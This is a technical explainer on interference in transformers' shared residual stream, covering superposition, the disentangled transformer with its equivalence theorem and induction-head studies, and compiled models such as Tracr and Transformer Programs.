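# Interference in the shared residual stream of transformers, and models that keep each layer's output separate

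## How layers communicate through one shared vector

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and learn to predict the next one. For each position in the text, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output to it. Because all the layers use the same coordinates, a researcher who inspects the vector sees only the sum of their outputs. This complicates mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights and internal activity how it computes what it does. Many theoretical studies avoid this problem by analysing networks in which each part has its own coordinates, such as the disentangled transformer, which appends each output to the stream instead of adding it. Whether their conclusions apply to ordinary transformers depends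 on how much trouble the adding causes.

### Reading and writing

A transformer first turns each token into a vector of fixed width. The width is 768 in GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models and one that researchers often study. A stack of layers then adjusts the vector, and each layer contains two kinds of components.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a "query" from the vector there and compares it with "keys" computed from the vectors at that position and all earlier ones. It turns the matches into weights that sum to one, uses them to average another set of vectors, the "values", and adds a transformed version of the average to the vector at the current position. A feed-forward layer (also called an MLP) works on each position separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers,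 passes it through a nonlinear function that flattens most negative results to nearly zero, and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward layers often transform features and retrieve facts.

If xₗ is the vector after l layers, the update is

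xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Attn(xₗ) + MLP(xₗ)

where Attn is the sum of the layer's heads. In this form both parts take the same input, an arrangement found in Pythia, a family of open models that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, probed for individual features. In GPT-2 the feed-forward layer comes second and reads a vector to which the heads have already added, so its term is MLP(xₗ + Attn(xₗ)). The difference matters little here. Unroll the recursion in either version and the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus every output so far, each with weight one.

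*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the practice of treating this sum as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. A component (a head, a feed-forward layer or a single neuron) reads from it by applying one matrix and writes to it by applying another, and whatever it writes stays there unless a later component adds the negative. Textbooks usually concatenate the results of a layer's heads and multiply the long vector by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and summing the products, so concatenation does not reserve part of the stream for any head.

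Components write to and read from the residual stream by matrix multiplication, so a write matrix and a later read matrix can be combined into one. If an early component writes with matrix W and a later one reads with matrix R, the product RW contains the virtual weights between them. These weights give the effective connection from each unit of the early component to each unit of the later one, even with many layers in between. An attention head has three read matrices, for queries, keys and values, so it has three sets of virtual weights from each earlier component.

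A mechanism called the induction head uses such a connection. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later repeats "Marie". At the position of "Curie", a head in an early layer has written into the stream that the preceding token was "Marie". At the second "Marie", a head in a later layer uses this information to attend to "Curie" and raises the probability that "Curie" comes next. Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in two-layer transformers without feed-forward layers. A virtual weight matrix connects what the early head writes to what the later head reads as its key.

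### Crowding

Together, the layers write to the residual stream in many more directions than it has coordinates. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads, and each head can write in 64 independent directions. It also has 3,072 neurons per layer, or 36,864 in all, each with one output direction. That makes 46,080 output directions for 768 coordinates, or 60 per coordinate by the last layer. Elhage and colleagues made a similar calculation for a 50-layer model. At its halfway point, the stream has to connect 100 neurons per coordinate in the earlier layers with 100 per coordinate in the later ones.

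These counts of directions don't measure how many carry distinct or important information. Elhage and colleagues also saw signs that the pressure on the stream is uneven. In wide models, the token vectors are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the stream free for other uses. But some neurons write nearly the negative of the direction they read, which may clear space that other layers had filled.

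When two components write to the stream along overlapping directions, a later component that reads one output also picks up part of the other. Suppose component A writes the number a along a unit vector u, and component B writes b along a unit vector v, where the cosine between u and v is 0.3. The stream then holds au + bv. A later component that reads A's output by taking the dot product with u gets a + 0.3b. If a = 2 and b = 1, it gets 2.3 instead of 2. If a = 0 and b = 5, it gets 1.5 even though A wrote nothing. The unwanted term 0.3b is interference, and the factor 0.3 is the virtual weight from B to the later component. If the two outputs are concatenated instead of added, the stream becomes the longer vector (au, bv). The later component can then apply u to the first half and zeros to the second, which gives exactly a.

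A reader can also recover a without error from the shared stream, without concatenation. With two writers, it can use the direction (u − 0.3v)/0.91, whose dot product is 1 with u and 0 with v. This method works for any number of writers whose directions are linearly independent, which is impossible once there are more writers than coordinates. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the limit in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If n independent signals of equal variance share m coordinates, even the best set of linear readers leaves a total error equal to the variance of n − m signals. GPT-2 small has 46,080 output directions and 768 coordinates, so if every direction always carried such a signal, the error would be 98% of the total variance.

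Separate coordinates do not completely isolate the outputs either, because most transformers normalise the vector before each read, subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread. Elhage and colleagues fold nearly all of this into the neighbouring matrices, except the division, which depends on everything in the stream. In the earlier concatenated vector with a = 2, the length is 2.24 when b = 1 and 5.39 when b = 5. Dividing by the length therefore gives a reading of A that drops from 0.89 to 0.37, although B wrote nothing to A's coordinates.

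Hewitt makes a broader version of this complaint in a short undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. The stream is a sum of outputs, but the outputs depend on one another nonlinearly. Adding a vector to the stream at layer 10 changes the input and output of every later layer, so the final state does not simply shift by that vector or by any simple function of it. Hewitt concludes that the architecture alone does not guarantee that methods assuming linearity will work, so they need empirical support. This is correct, and it limits what virtual weights can show, because they describe the direct connection between two components before normalisation and the nonlinear functions are applied. For a given input, the vector at a given depth is still the sum of what the components below it wrote, and the overlap in the example above is an overlap in that sum.

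### Superposition

Trained transformers do work, so their signals cannot all be present at once. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the network's activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn to do this. They trained a network to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, in directions that were not perpendicular.

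Shi and colleagues work through a simple example in which two features share a single number h. Each feature is independently active (1) with probability p and inactive (0) otherwise, and h stores the first feature minus the second. A reader that keeps only the positive part of h recovers the first feature, and a reader that keeps only the negative part recovers the second. Both fail when the two features are active together, which happens with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p². If h stores only one feature and the other is always reported as absent, the expected squared error is p. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it.

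Overlap is tolerable because a rare feature is seldom active, so it seldom interferes with the others. Gurnee and colleagues add that it also matters whether overlapping features are active together. If only one of two overlapping features is active, the network has to distinguish a strong signal from a weak one, which a nonlinear function does easily. If both are active, it has to treat a medium signal and a strong one as the same, which is much harder. Features that are never active together are therefore ideal candidates for overlap. For example, the phrases "social security" and "prime factors" cannot both end at the same token.

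By the same reasoning, the crowded stream of GPT-2 small can work, at least in theory. If 46,080 directions are spread as evenly as possible through 768 dimensions, the typical cosine between two of them is only about 0.036. The squares of these cosines still add up to 59 for each direction, so if every direction were active, a component reading one of them would pick up 59 times as much unwanted variance as signal. If each direction is instead active one time in a thousand, with independent values averaging zero, the interference is typically about a quarter the size of one active signal. A threshold removes most of that, and feed-forward neurons have something like one. The values that an attention head copies do not pass through a threshold, so any interference the head picks up is copied to the new position too.

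Superposition is less well established in large language models than frequent use of the word suggests, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis there. The most familiar evidence is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, but neurons can become polysemantic for other reasons.

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish between storing features in superposition and computing them in superposition. In storage, features that one layer has already computed are compressed into fewer coordinates than there are features, and the stream carries them to a later layer. Computation in superposition happens inside a feed-forward layer that has more features to compute than neurons, so each neuron takes part in many calculations. Only the storage problem follows directly from the shared stream. If every component in GPT-2 small had its own coordinates,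 each feed-forward layer would still have 3,072 neurons, which would quite possibly be as polysemantic as before.

Computing features also requires much more width than storing them. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) about networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of n logical ANDs of pairs of inputs. Storing the n answers requires a width that grows as log n when only a few features are active at a time. Computing them requires a width of at least about √(n log n) if depth and numerical precision are fixed.

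Researchers use sparse dictionaries to try to undo superposition after a model is trained. The usual kind is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that expands an activation vector into a much wider layer, allows only a few units there to be active, and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, one per unit. A transcoder has the same structure but learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so its units can stand in for the layer's neurons. Virtual weights between such units tend to be easier to interpret than those between neurons. However, the units may not be the features the network itself uses. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting point scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*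 (2026) explains that even perfect features would still have to pass through the narrow stream, which creates unwanted virtual weights between them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied these "interference weights" in isolation in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

### Three possible causes

Addition, limited width and training pressure are separate causes of overlap in the residual stream, and each has its own remedy.

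Adding outputs into one vector allows them to overlap but doesn't force them to. Concatenation is the special case of addition in which every component writes zeros outside its own coordinates, and a wide enough ordinary transformer could learn to do this. Elhage and colleagues note that attention heads, which each write in only 64 or 128 dimensions, can easily use disjoint parts of the stream. Because the stream's width is limited, some overlap becomes unavoidable once the directions in use outnumber the coordinates.

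Training can produce overlap where neither of these requires it. Some of this overlap is useful. Two heads that favour the same next word can both promote it by writing along the same direction, and a component that deletes an earlier output has to write along that output's direction. Some of it may be accidental. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work both surveys discuss, found that in small models with at least as many neurons as features, random initialisation can put several features on one neuron and regularisation can keep them there. That result is about neurons, but training also affects the stream. The architecture does not favour any coordinate of the stream, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match and get the same model, yet real models do favour particular coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* ruled out layer normalisation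 and rounding error as the source and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates one coordinate at a time.

If adding layer outputs together is the main cause of interference, appending them instead should make a model much easier to read. If the main cause is the stream's limited width, a wider stream should do nearly as well. If it is training, neither change will help much unless the training changes too. Experiments rarely separate these causes cleanly, because appending outputs also widens the stream. GPT-2 small would need a stream of 19,200 coordinates, 25 times its present width, to store the token vector, each head's 64 numbers and each feed-forward layer's 768 separately. Even then, the 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward layer would share 768 coordinates.

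## The disentangled transformer: appending outputs instead of adding them

The disentangled transformer is based on a design that Friedman, Wettig and Chen introduced in 2023. Nichani, Damian and Lee turned it into the formal model that later papers use in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024). This model has attention heads but no feed-forward layers.

### Definition and size

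For a vocabulary of S tokens and sequences of T positions, the input vector at each position has S coordinates for the token and T for the position. One coordinate in each group is 1, marking the token or its position, and the rest are 0 (a "one-hot" code). The initial width is therefore d₀ = S + T, and the model learns no token vectors.

An ordinary head has separate query and key matrices, but only their product affects where the head attends, so a disentangled head has a single square matrix A. If hᵢ is the vector at position i, written as a row, the head gives position j the score hᵢAhⱼᵀ. As usual, the softmax function turns these scores into attention weights, and the head uses them to average the vectors at the current and earlier positions. An ordinary head would multiply this average by a value matrix and add the result to the stream. A disentangled head appends the whole average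 unchanged. A layer with m heads therefore multiplies the width by 1 + m:

dₗ = (1 + m)dₗ₋₁

After the last layer, an output matrix maps the long vector to scores for the next token. This matrix also replaces the value matrices, which the model omits.

As a result, each coordinate has a fixed meaning. With two layers of one head each, the final vector has four blocks:

- the position's own token and place;
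- the average token and place at the positions the first head attended to;
- the same average for the second head;
- the average of what the first head had already fetched to the positions the second head attended to.

In their main experiments, Nichani and colleagues use 10 tokens and 20 positions, which gives stream widths of 30, 60 and 120. The rule is unworkable at the scale of a language model. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of 1,024 positions, so its stream would start with 51,281 coordinates, become 13 times wider at each of the 12 layers, and end with about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ coordinates.

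A disentangled head appends a copy of everything it read instead of just 64 numbers of its own, so the 19,200 coordinates that would keep GPT-2 small's outputs apart are not enough here. The final vector needs one block for every route from the input. At each of the 12 layers, information either stays where it is or moves through one of 12 heads, which makes 13¹² routes. The growth is exponential because the disentangled transformer drops the value matrices, which an ordinary head uses to compress what it has read before writing it. With compressed outputs, concatenation would make the stream grow only in proportion to the number of layers.

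### What the equivalence theorem covers

Nichani and colleagues prove that the two designs can compute the same functions. Any ordinary attention-only transformer, whatever its width, has a disentangled counterpart with the same number of layers and heads that gives the same output for every input. Conversely, any disentangled transformer has an ordinary counterpart with the same number of layers and heads, provided the ordinary model's stream is as wide as the disentangled model's final vector.

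The converse, that an ordinary transformer can reproduce a disentangled one, is easier to show. The ordinary model's stream has the disentangled model's full final width and starts with zeros everywhere except in the first d₀ coordinates. Each head's value matrix then moves the head's average into the next empty block.

For the other direction, let h be the ordinary stream and h̃ the disentangled one, with one row per position. The proof shows by induction that after every layer

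h = h̃Zᵀ

where Z is a matrix that depends on the ordinary model's weights but not on the input. At the start, the ordinary vector is the sum of a token vector (a column of a matrix E) and a position vector (a column of a matrix P). This is the one-hot vector multiplied by [E P]ᵀ, so Z = [E P].

Now suppose that the relation holds before some layer. An ordinary head with query matrix Q and key matrix K computes the scores hQKᵀhᵀ, which equal h̃(ZᵀQKᵀZ)h̃ᵀ. If the disentangled head has A = ZᵀQKᵀZ, its scores are identical and it attends to the same positions with the same weights. (The appendix misprints V for K where it defines this matrix, but the derivation has the right letter.) The ordinary head averages h and multiplies the result by Vᵀ, where V is its value matrix. That equals the average of h̃ multiplied by (VZ)ᵀ, and the average of h̃ is what the disentangled head has just appended.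 The relation therefore holds after the layer too, with a wider matrix:

Z_new = [Z, V₁Z, …, VₘZ]

If W is the ordinary model's output matrix, the disentangled model uses WZ.

The theorem leaves out feed-forward layers and normalisation, both of which GPT-2 has. The same argument would cover feed-forward layers if one appended the neurons' activations to h̃ and their output vectors to Z. Normalisation is harder to include because the size of h depends on Z, and a disentangled transformer has no operation that computes that size.

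The width condition also makes the equivalence asymmetric. Representing a disentangled model with GPT-2 small's dimensions as an ordinary transformer requires a residual stream of 10¹⁸ coordinates, while GPT-2 small has 768. An ordinary model of width d corresponds to a very restricted disentangled model, in which every attention matrix has the form ZᵀMZ and rank at most d, and heads in the same layer share the same Z. Each column of Z is the direction in which the ordinary stream stores one disentangled coordinate, and some of these directions must overlap if Z has more than d columns.

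Suppose a head should attend to earlier copies of the current token. In a disentangled model, A can be the identity matrix on the token coordinates, which gives a matching token a score of 1 and every other token 0. In an ordinary transformer, setting QKᵀ to the identity gives A = ZᵀZ, the matrix of dot products between the stored directions. If the unit vectors for "cat" and "dog" have a cosine of 0.3, "dog" receives a score of 0.3 when the current token is "cat". Another choice of Q and K can correct this pair, but not every pair at once.

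The theorem therefore does not make an ordinary model easier to read. Rewriting GPT-2 small's attention layers in disentangled form would give every coordinate of the stream a clear meaning, but the attention matrices would be astronomically large and full of unwanted entries, which are virtual weights between the outputs of earlier heads. The translation moves the interference from the stream into the weights, where it affects the output exactly as before.

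The two kinds of model also train differently. Gradient descent on a disentangled model can adjust each entry of A separately. In an ordinary model, it adjusts E, P, Q, K and V, and changing E also changes Z and therefore every attention matrix in the network. So two models that can represent the same function may learn it through different steps, or may learn different functions.

None of this matters for some questions, such as how long a transformer takes to run. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves lower bounds on that time for transformers with many heads and layers, and extends them from summed head outputs to concatenated ones. But most papers that adopt the disentangled transformer study what a trained model learns, which requires evidence beyond the theorem.

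### Finding a hidden graph

Nichani and colleagues trained their model on sequences with a hidden structure. Most positions have one earlier position as their "parent", and the graph of parents stays the same throughout training. Each sequence has a new random table of transition probabilities, and each token with a parent is drawn from the table's row for the parent's token. The last token is random, and the model has to predict the next token from the table's row for that last token. The model's input includes neither the graph nor the table, so it has to learn the graph from many sequences and estimate the table from the current one.

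The two-layer model had one head per layer and 5,700 weights, all zero at the start. After training, only three blocks, with 600 weights between them, had grown large:

- In the first attention matrix, the block that compares positions with positions came to match the hidden graph.
- In the second, the block that compares the current token with the token the first head had appended at each earlier position became a multiple of the identity.
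- In the output matrix, the block that reads the tokens the second head had averaged also became a multiple of the identity.

Together these blocks form an induction head. At every position, the first head fetches the parent's token. At the last position, the second head attends to every position whose parent's token matches the last token, and averages the tokens there. Suppose each position's parent is the position before it and the sequence is D A B A C A B A. The tokens that came after an A are B, C and B, so the model predicts B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. The induction head that completes "Marie" with "Curie" does the same with a single match.

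Because each layer's output has its own coordinates, a researcher can read this directly from the weights. In an ordinary transformer, the researcher would first have to find the directions that hold the fetched token.

Nichani and colleagues also explain why the first head finds the graph. Early in training, the gradient for the weight from position i to position j is larger when the token at j carries more information about the token at i. Any other earlier token is related to the token at i only through i's parent, so it carries less information than the parent does. The parent's weight therefore grows fastest, and the softmax eventually gives it nearly all the attention. However, the proof applies to a reduced model in which all weights outside the useful blocks are fixed at zero (or, for the output matrix, at their final values) and the first layer finishes training before the second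 starts. The proof assumes the legible structure seen in the experiment, so it does not show that gradient descent must find this structure among all 5,700 weights.

The experimental results are fairly robust. On 20 random graphs with three tokens, the first head gave the true parent 84% of its attention on average. When each position had two or three parents and the first layer had as many heads, each head learned to attend to a different parent. This required small random starting weights, because heads that start out identical receive identical gradients.

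Nichani and colleagues also trained an ordinary transformer with a stream of 30 coordinates, a quarter of what the theorem would require. It used fixed random vectors for tokens and positions and had a small feed-forward layer between its attention layers. The average attention of its first head again came close to the hidden graph, although on a random graph the positions without a parent attended to the first token instead of spreading their attention evenly. This suggests that the first step does not depend on separate coordinates, but it is weaker evidence about the second step, in which a head has to read the fetched token from a vector where it shares coordinates with other information.

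### Do ordinary transformers learn the same thing?

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use the model for other tasks, and most of them cite the equivalence theorem to justify it. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) choose concatenation "for ease of interpretation and analysis" and say that it has the same representational power, but their result is about training. Transformers that learn to predict each token from the preceding n − 1 tokens tend to get stuck for a while at solutions that use fewer of them. They prove that the gradient almost vanishes at such solutions.

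Some of this should apply to ordinary models too. By the chain rule, if the gradient of a full disentangled model is exactly zero at some point, it is also zero for any ordinary model that translates to that point. But Varre and colleagues study a simplified two-layer version with several matrices fixed, and its gradient approaches zero only as the weights and sequence length go to infinity. The theorem does not show how long an ordinary model would stay near such a point.

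Training ordinary transformers on the same task is a better test. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) provides the most direct evidence. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues started with an ordinary model and simplified it afterwards. Their two-layer attention-only transformer read a list of labelled items and had to give the label of one of them. To interpret it, they multiplied its trained matrices by the token and position vectors, and by what the heads turn those vectors into. This applies the translation ZᵀQKᵀZ from the equivalence theorem to a trained model. In each resulting matrix, one diagonal in one block dominated, and together these blocks formed an induction head. The other entries contained some noise, which they attribute to random initialisation and the randomness of training.

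They switched to a disentangled version only at this point. It has 28D² weights, where D is the length of the vectors for items and labels. They proved that, with zero initial weights and idealised data, training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the size of D. Three of the 19 are enough for an induction head, which emerged slightly sooner when the others were held at zero. They also proved that, when only those three can change, the time until the induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. Their results from the ordinary model support the mechanism but not the timing, which they derived for the simplified model.

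Attention maps are less conclusive than weights because they show which tokens a head attends to, but not what information it copies from them. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) compared such maps on a task in which each token depends on the token a fixed number of steps back. This number, the lag, varies between sequences, so the model has to infer it. They designed a three-layer disentangled transformer by hand for this task. Its first layer computes how well each lag explains each token, the second collects these scores, and the third copies the token at the best lag.

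They then trained disentangled and ordinary transformers from scratch. Both kinds predicted as well as the hand-built model, and all three had nearly identical attention maps in the first and third layers. The maps in the second layer differed somewhat, probably because there are many valid ways to collect the scores. On sequences of 128 tokens, ordinary models with a stream of 64 coordinates did as well as the others. For the same sequences, the appending rule gives a final width of 2,128 with a vocabulary of five tokens, three lags and three heads in the middle layer.

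The hand-built model also shows that concatenation keeps the outputs of different heads apart but does not stop a single head from mixing what it reads from different positions. The first head stores the score for each lag in the coordinate of the position that many steps back. The score for lag 2 at position 10 and the score for lag 1 at position 9 therefore both go into coordinate 8. If a head in the second layer averages the vectors from these two positions, it mixes scores for different lags. D'Angelo and colleagues avoid this by using as many heads as lags, with each head reading only positions whose scores are stored in different coordinates.

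When D'Angelo and colleagues gave the second layer fewer heads than lags, trained models did better than the corresponding hand-built one. In ordinary transformers, the first and third layers still worked as expected, but the second seemed to store the scores in superposition, in a way they could not interpret. The readable algorithm therefore described the trained models well when there was a head for every lag, but no longer described the middle layer when there were fewer heads. Real language models are presumably more like the case with fewer heads, since they have far more to track than they have heads.

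A follow-up paper, *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026), solves the clash by adding coordinates. In its task, each token depends on one of the last few tokens, chosen at random, and the model has to infer how often each lag is chosen. Each head appends its usual average and a short vector that depends on the distance to the position it read. The scores for different lags then have separate coordinates, and one head per layer is enough. With m heads and dₚ coordinates for this vector, the width becomes dₗ₋₁ + m(dₗ₋₁ + dₚ).

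The hand-built version carries out one step of mirror descent, an optimisation method that multiplies each probability by a factor and then rescales them to sum to one. Trained disentangled and ordinary models both matched its predictions, and their attention maps had the same structure. D'Angelo and Flammarion also cite the equivalence theorem, but Nichani and colleagues proved it for models that encode each token's absolute position rather than its distance from other tokens. The match with trained ordinary models therefore supports their case more strongly than the theorem does.

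Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, call the disentangled transformer a "reasonable proxy" for the standard one. Their models receive a table of the direct links in a graph and must decide which pairs of nodes are connected by a path. In their disentangled version, each layer multiplies three copies of what it has so far, which triples the maximum length of the paths the model can detect. With L layers and no negative weights, the model can handle paths of at most 3ᴸ links. When too many training graphs contain longer paths, it learns the shortcut of guessing that two nodes are connected if both have many links.

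This version is further from an ordinary transformer than Nichani and colleagues' model. It replaces the softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero, and its output matrix is fixed, so the published theorem does not cover ordinary transformers. Even so, ordinary two-layer transformers were also reliable only up to nine links. When Ye and colleagues removed graphs with longer paths from the training data, ordinary models learned to handle pairs of separate ten-node chains, on which they had previously failed almost every time. These results measure only the models' predictions, and an ordinary model could reach the same limit with a different internal arrangement. But the theory predicted both the limit and the remedy, which suggests that the disentangled model is more than a loose analogy for ordinary transformers.

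These studies provide reasonable evidence that small ordinary transformers often learn the algorithm that theorists find in disentangled ones. They provide much less evidence about interference, because most of the tasks require a position to keep only a fetched token or a few scores, while a language model has to keep far more at once.

### Near-orthogonality at real widths

Muşat and colleagues also defend the disentangled model without relying on the equivalence theorem. They write that a disentangled stream is equivalent to a very wide ordinary one, in which all activations become almost orthogonal. If activations were almost orthogonal at the widths used in practice, the disentangled model would approximate even large networks well.

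Random directions in d dimensions become more nearly perpendicular as d grows, but their small overlaps add up. If n other outputs of equal size point in random directions, the interference is typically √(n/d) times the signal. By the end of GPT-2 small, 144 heads have each added one vector at every position. For any one head's output, n = 143 and d = 768, so the interference is about 43% of the signal, not counting the feed-forward layers.

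Reducing the overlap to 10% would take a stream of 14,300 coordinates. Storing the token vector and every head's 64 numbers separately would take only 9,984, with no overlap. So if the aim is to keep heads apart, compact concatenation needs fewer coordinates than a very wide shared stream.

Larger models do not necessarily have less interference, because they usually have more heads as well as a wider stream. The width is normally the number of heads per layer times the size of each head, so the number of heads per coordinate is the number of layers divided by the head size, whatever the width. For GPT-2 small this ratio is 12/64, or 0.19. GPT-3 has 12,288 coordinates, 96 layers and a head size of 128, which gives a ratio of 0.75. By the same calculation, its interference is about 87% of the signal, twice as much as in GPT-2 small, even though its stream is 16 times as wide.

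Random directions are only a baseline. Many heads may write almost nothing at a given position, which would reduce interference. Training can also make heads write in different directions or in the same ones. Only measurements on trained models such as GPT-2 can show which effect is stronger.

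## Tracr and Transformer Programs: a reserved place for every variable

The appended stream that Nichani and colleagues formalised came out of an effort to build transformers that people can read as computer programs. Two projects from 2023 worked in opposite directions. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, turns a human-written program into transformer weights. Transformer Programs are networks that learn from data under constraints strict enough for software to convert them into Python code afterwards. Both build on RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published in 2021, and both give every variable its own coordinates.

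A RASP variable has one value at each position in the text. An elementwise instruction computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as a feed-forward layer does. A "select" instruction compares two variables at every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition. An "aggregate" instruction then averages a third variable over the marked positions. Together, select and aggregate do what an attention head does.

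### Compiling a small program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) explains the compiler with a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The program first sets the variable is_x to 1 wherever the token is x and to 0 elsewhere. It then averages is_x over the current and earlier positions and stores the result as frac_prevs.

The compiler works out every value each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the text length are limited. It gives each categorical variable, such as the token, a one-hot code and stores each numerical variable in a single coordinate. It then translates each instruction into a hand-designed feed-forward layer or attention head, and makes the stream wide enough for all the variables.

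This program needs 14 coordinates. Twelve describe the input (the token, its position and a constant 1), and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. On the text "x a c x", the layers do the following:

| Layer | Reads | Writes | Values written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | nothing | nothing | – |
| Feed-forward 1 | token | is_x | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Attention 2 | position (as query and key), is_x (as value) | frac_prevs | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
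| Feed-forward 2 | nothing | nothing | – |

The idle layers exist only because the architecture alternates the two layer types and starts with attention. In the second attention layer, each marked position gets a score of 100 and the others get 0, so the softmax divides the attention almost evenly among the marked positions. A start marker in front of the text gets a score of 50, so it receives attention only when the program marks no other position.

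Tracr produces an ordinary transformer without normalisation. Its layers add their outputs to one vector, and each layer writes zeros outside its own coordinates, so the outputs don't interfere. But the vector has to be wider, because Tracr reserves a variable's coordinates in every layer even if only one layer reads them.

### Narrowing the stream of a known program

Lindner and colleagues then narrowed the stream to see how this affected a program they already knew. They used a D × d matrix W, where D is the original width and d is the new, smaller one. A layer that would have written the row vector h now writes hW, and a later layer multiplies the stream by Wᵀ before reading, so it receives hWWᵀ instead of h. The diagonal entries of WWᵀ show how much of each variable survives, and the off-diagonal entries are interference between variables. W has the same role as Zᵀ in the equivalence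 theorem.

All layers share the same W, and training changes nothing else. It minimises the average over inputs of

L_out + Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − ĥᵢ‖²

where hᵢ is the output of layer i in the compiled model and ĥᵢ is the corresponding output in the compressed one. L_out compares the two models' final answers, using squared error for numbers and cross-entropy for categories. The second term rewards the compressed model for reaching the answer by the same steps. Each run took 300,000 training steps.

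For the program that counts x's, Lindner and colleagues tried a range of widths. With 6 coordinates the model did essentially as well as with the original 14, and below 6 it got worse. They looked at the 8-coordinate version in detail:

- The coordinate for the token x, is_x and frac_prevs, which the program needs, mostly kept separate dimensions.
- The coordinates for the tokens a, b and c, which the program never uses, disappeared.
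- The coordinates for the positions overlapped.
- The coordinate for the token x and is_x also shared some of their space.

Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions along which data vary most, made a different selection because it ignores what the program uses.

The overlap between positions fits the usual account of superposition, since a token has only one position and the position coordinates are never active together. The overlap between the token x and is_x does not, because both are active whenever an x appears. Lindner and colleagues attribute this second overlap to the information the two variables share. It does little harm here because both variables have the same value by the time the second attention layer reads is_x. The interference only multiplies the reading by a constant, which W can correct. Counting overlapping directions can therefore overstate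 the damage.

A second program gave a less reassuring result. It sorts a list of distinct numbers by computing each number's target position and then moving the number there. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the compiled model stayed around 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to how the two models store the target position. The compiled model uses a one-hot code, while the compressed model seems to use a single number. W could do this without any change to the layers by placing the codes for positions 1, 2, 3 and so on at different distances along one line.

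A narrow stream can change how a model represents a variable as well as add noise to it. The model still sorts correctly, but someone who knew the original program and looked for the one-hot code would not find it. This happened even though the layers were frozen and the training objective penalised departures from the original steps. An ordinary model's representations are much less constrained, because all its weights are trained together with no such penalty. The experiment covers only two tiny programs, but it separates the effect of width from that of addition better than most experiments do, because the layers add their outputs in both the wide and the narrow versions.

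### Compiled models as test cases

Researchers also use compiled models to test interpretability methods, because the program each model was compiled from is its correct explanation. Nobody knows the correct explanation of a trained network in advance, so a method's results are hard to check. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues used Tracr models to evaluate a method that finds circuits automatically. But each variable in a compiled model has its own coordinates, which makes the model unusually easy to read, and a method could pass the test by relying on that. Lindner and colleagues therefore advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

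Later projects have tried to make the test more realistic. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) translates Tracr models into transformers whose weights have the same distribution as those of trained transformers. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a pre-trained language model, layer by layer, to reproduce the internal representations of a compiled algorithm, so that at least one algorithm in the model is known.

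Small compiled models are still useful for questions about mechanism. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiles two programs that detect an a followed by a b. One uses a joint rule, and the other combines separate checks for the two letters. Their outputs agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of one to four letters, so only their internal activity can distinguish them. In a related result, *ALTA* (2025), which introduces an alternative to RASP with its own compiler, proves that if a program is not minimal for a set of training examples, some compiled weights can change freely without affecting any prediction on those examples.

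### Learning a program from data

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, wanted readable programs that nobody had to write. In their design, the stream starts with two variables, the token and its position, each stored as a one-hot code of k coordinates. Every attention head chooses one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. It also learns a table that assigns exactly one key value to each query value. The head attends to the nearest position with the matching key, or to the start marker if there is none. It copies the value variable from that position and appends it to the stream as a new variable. With L layers of H heads, the final width is

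(2 + LH)k

This stream grows much more slowly than Nichani and colleagues' version, because each head appends only one variable. With GPT-2 small's heads and vocabulary, the formula gives about 7.3 million coordinates instead of 10¹⁸. That is still about 9,600 times the model's real width.

The full design also has heads that count matching positions and feed-forward modules that read two variables and look up the result in a table.

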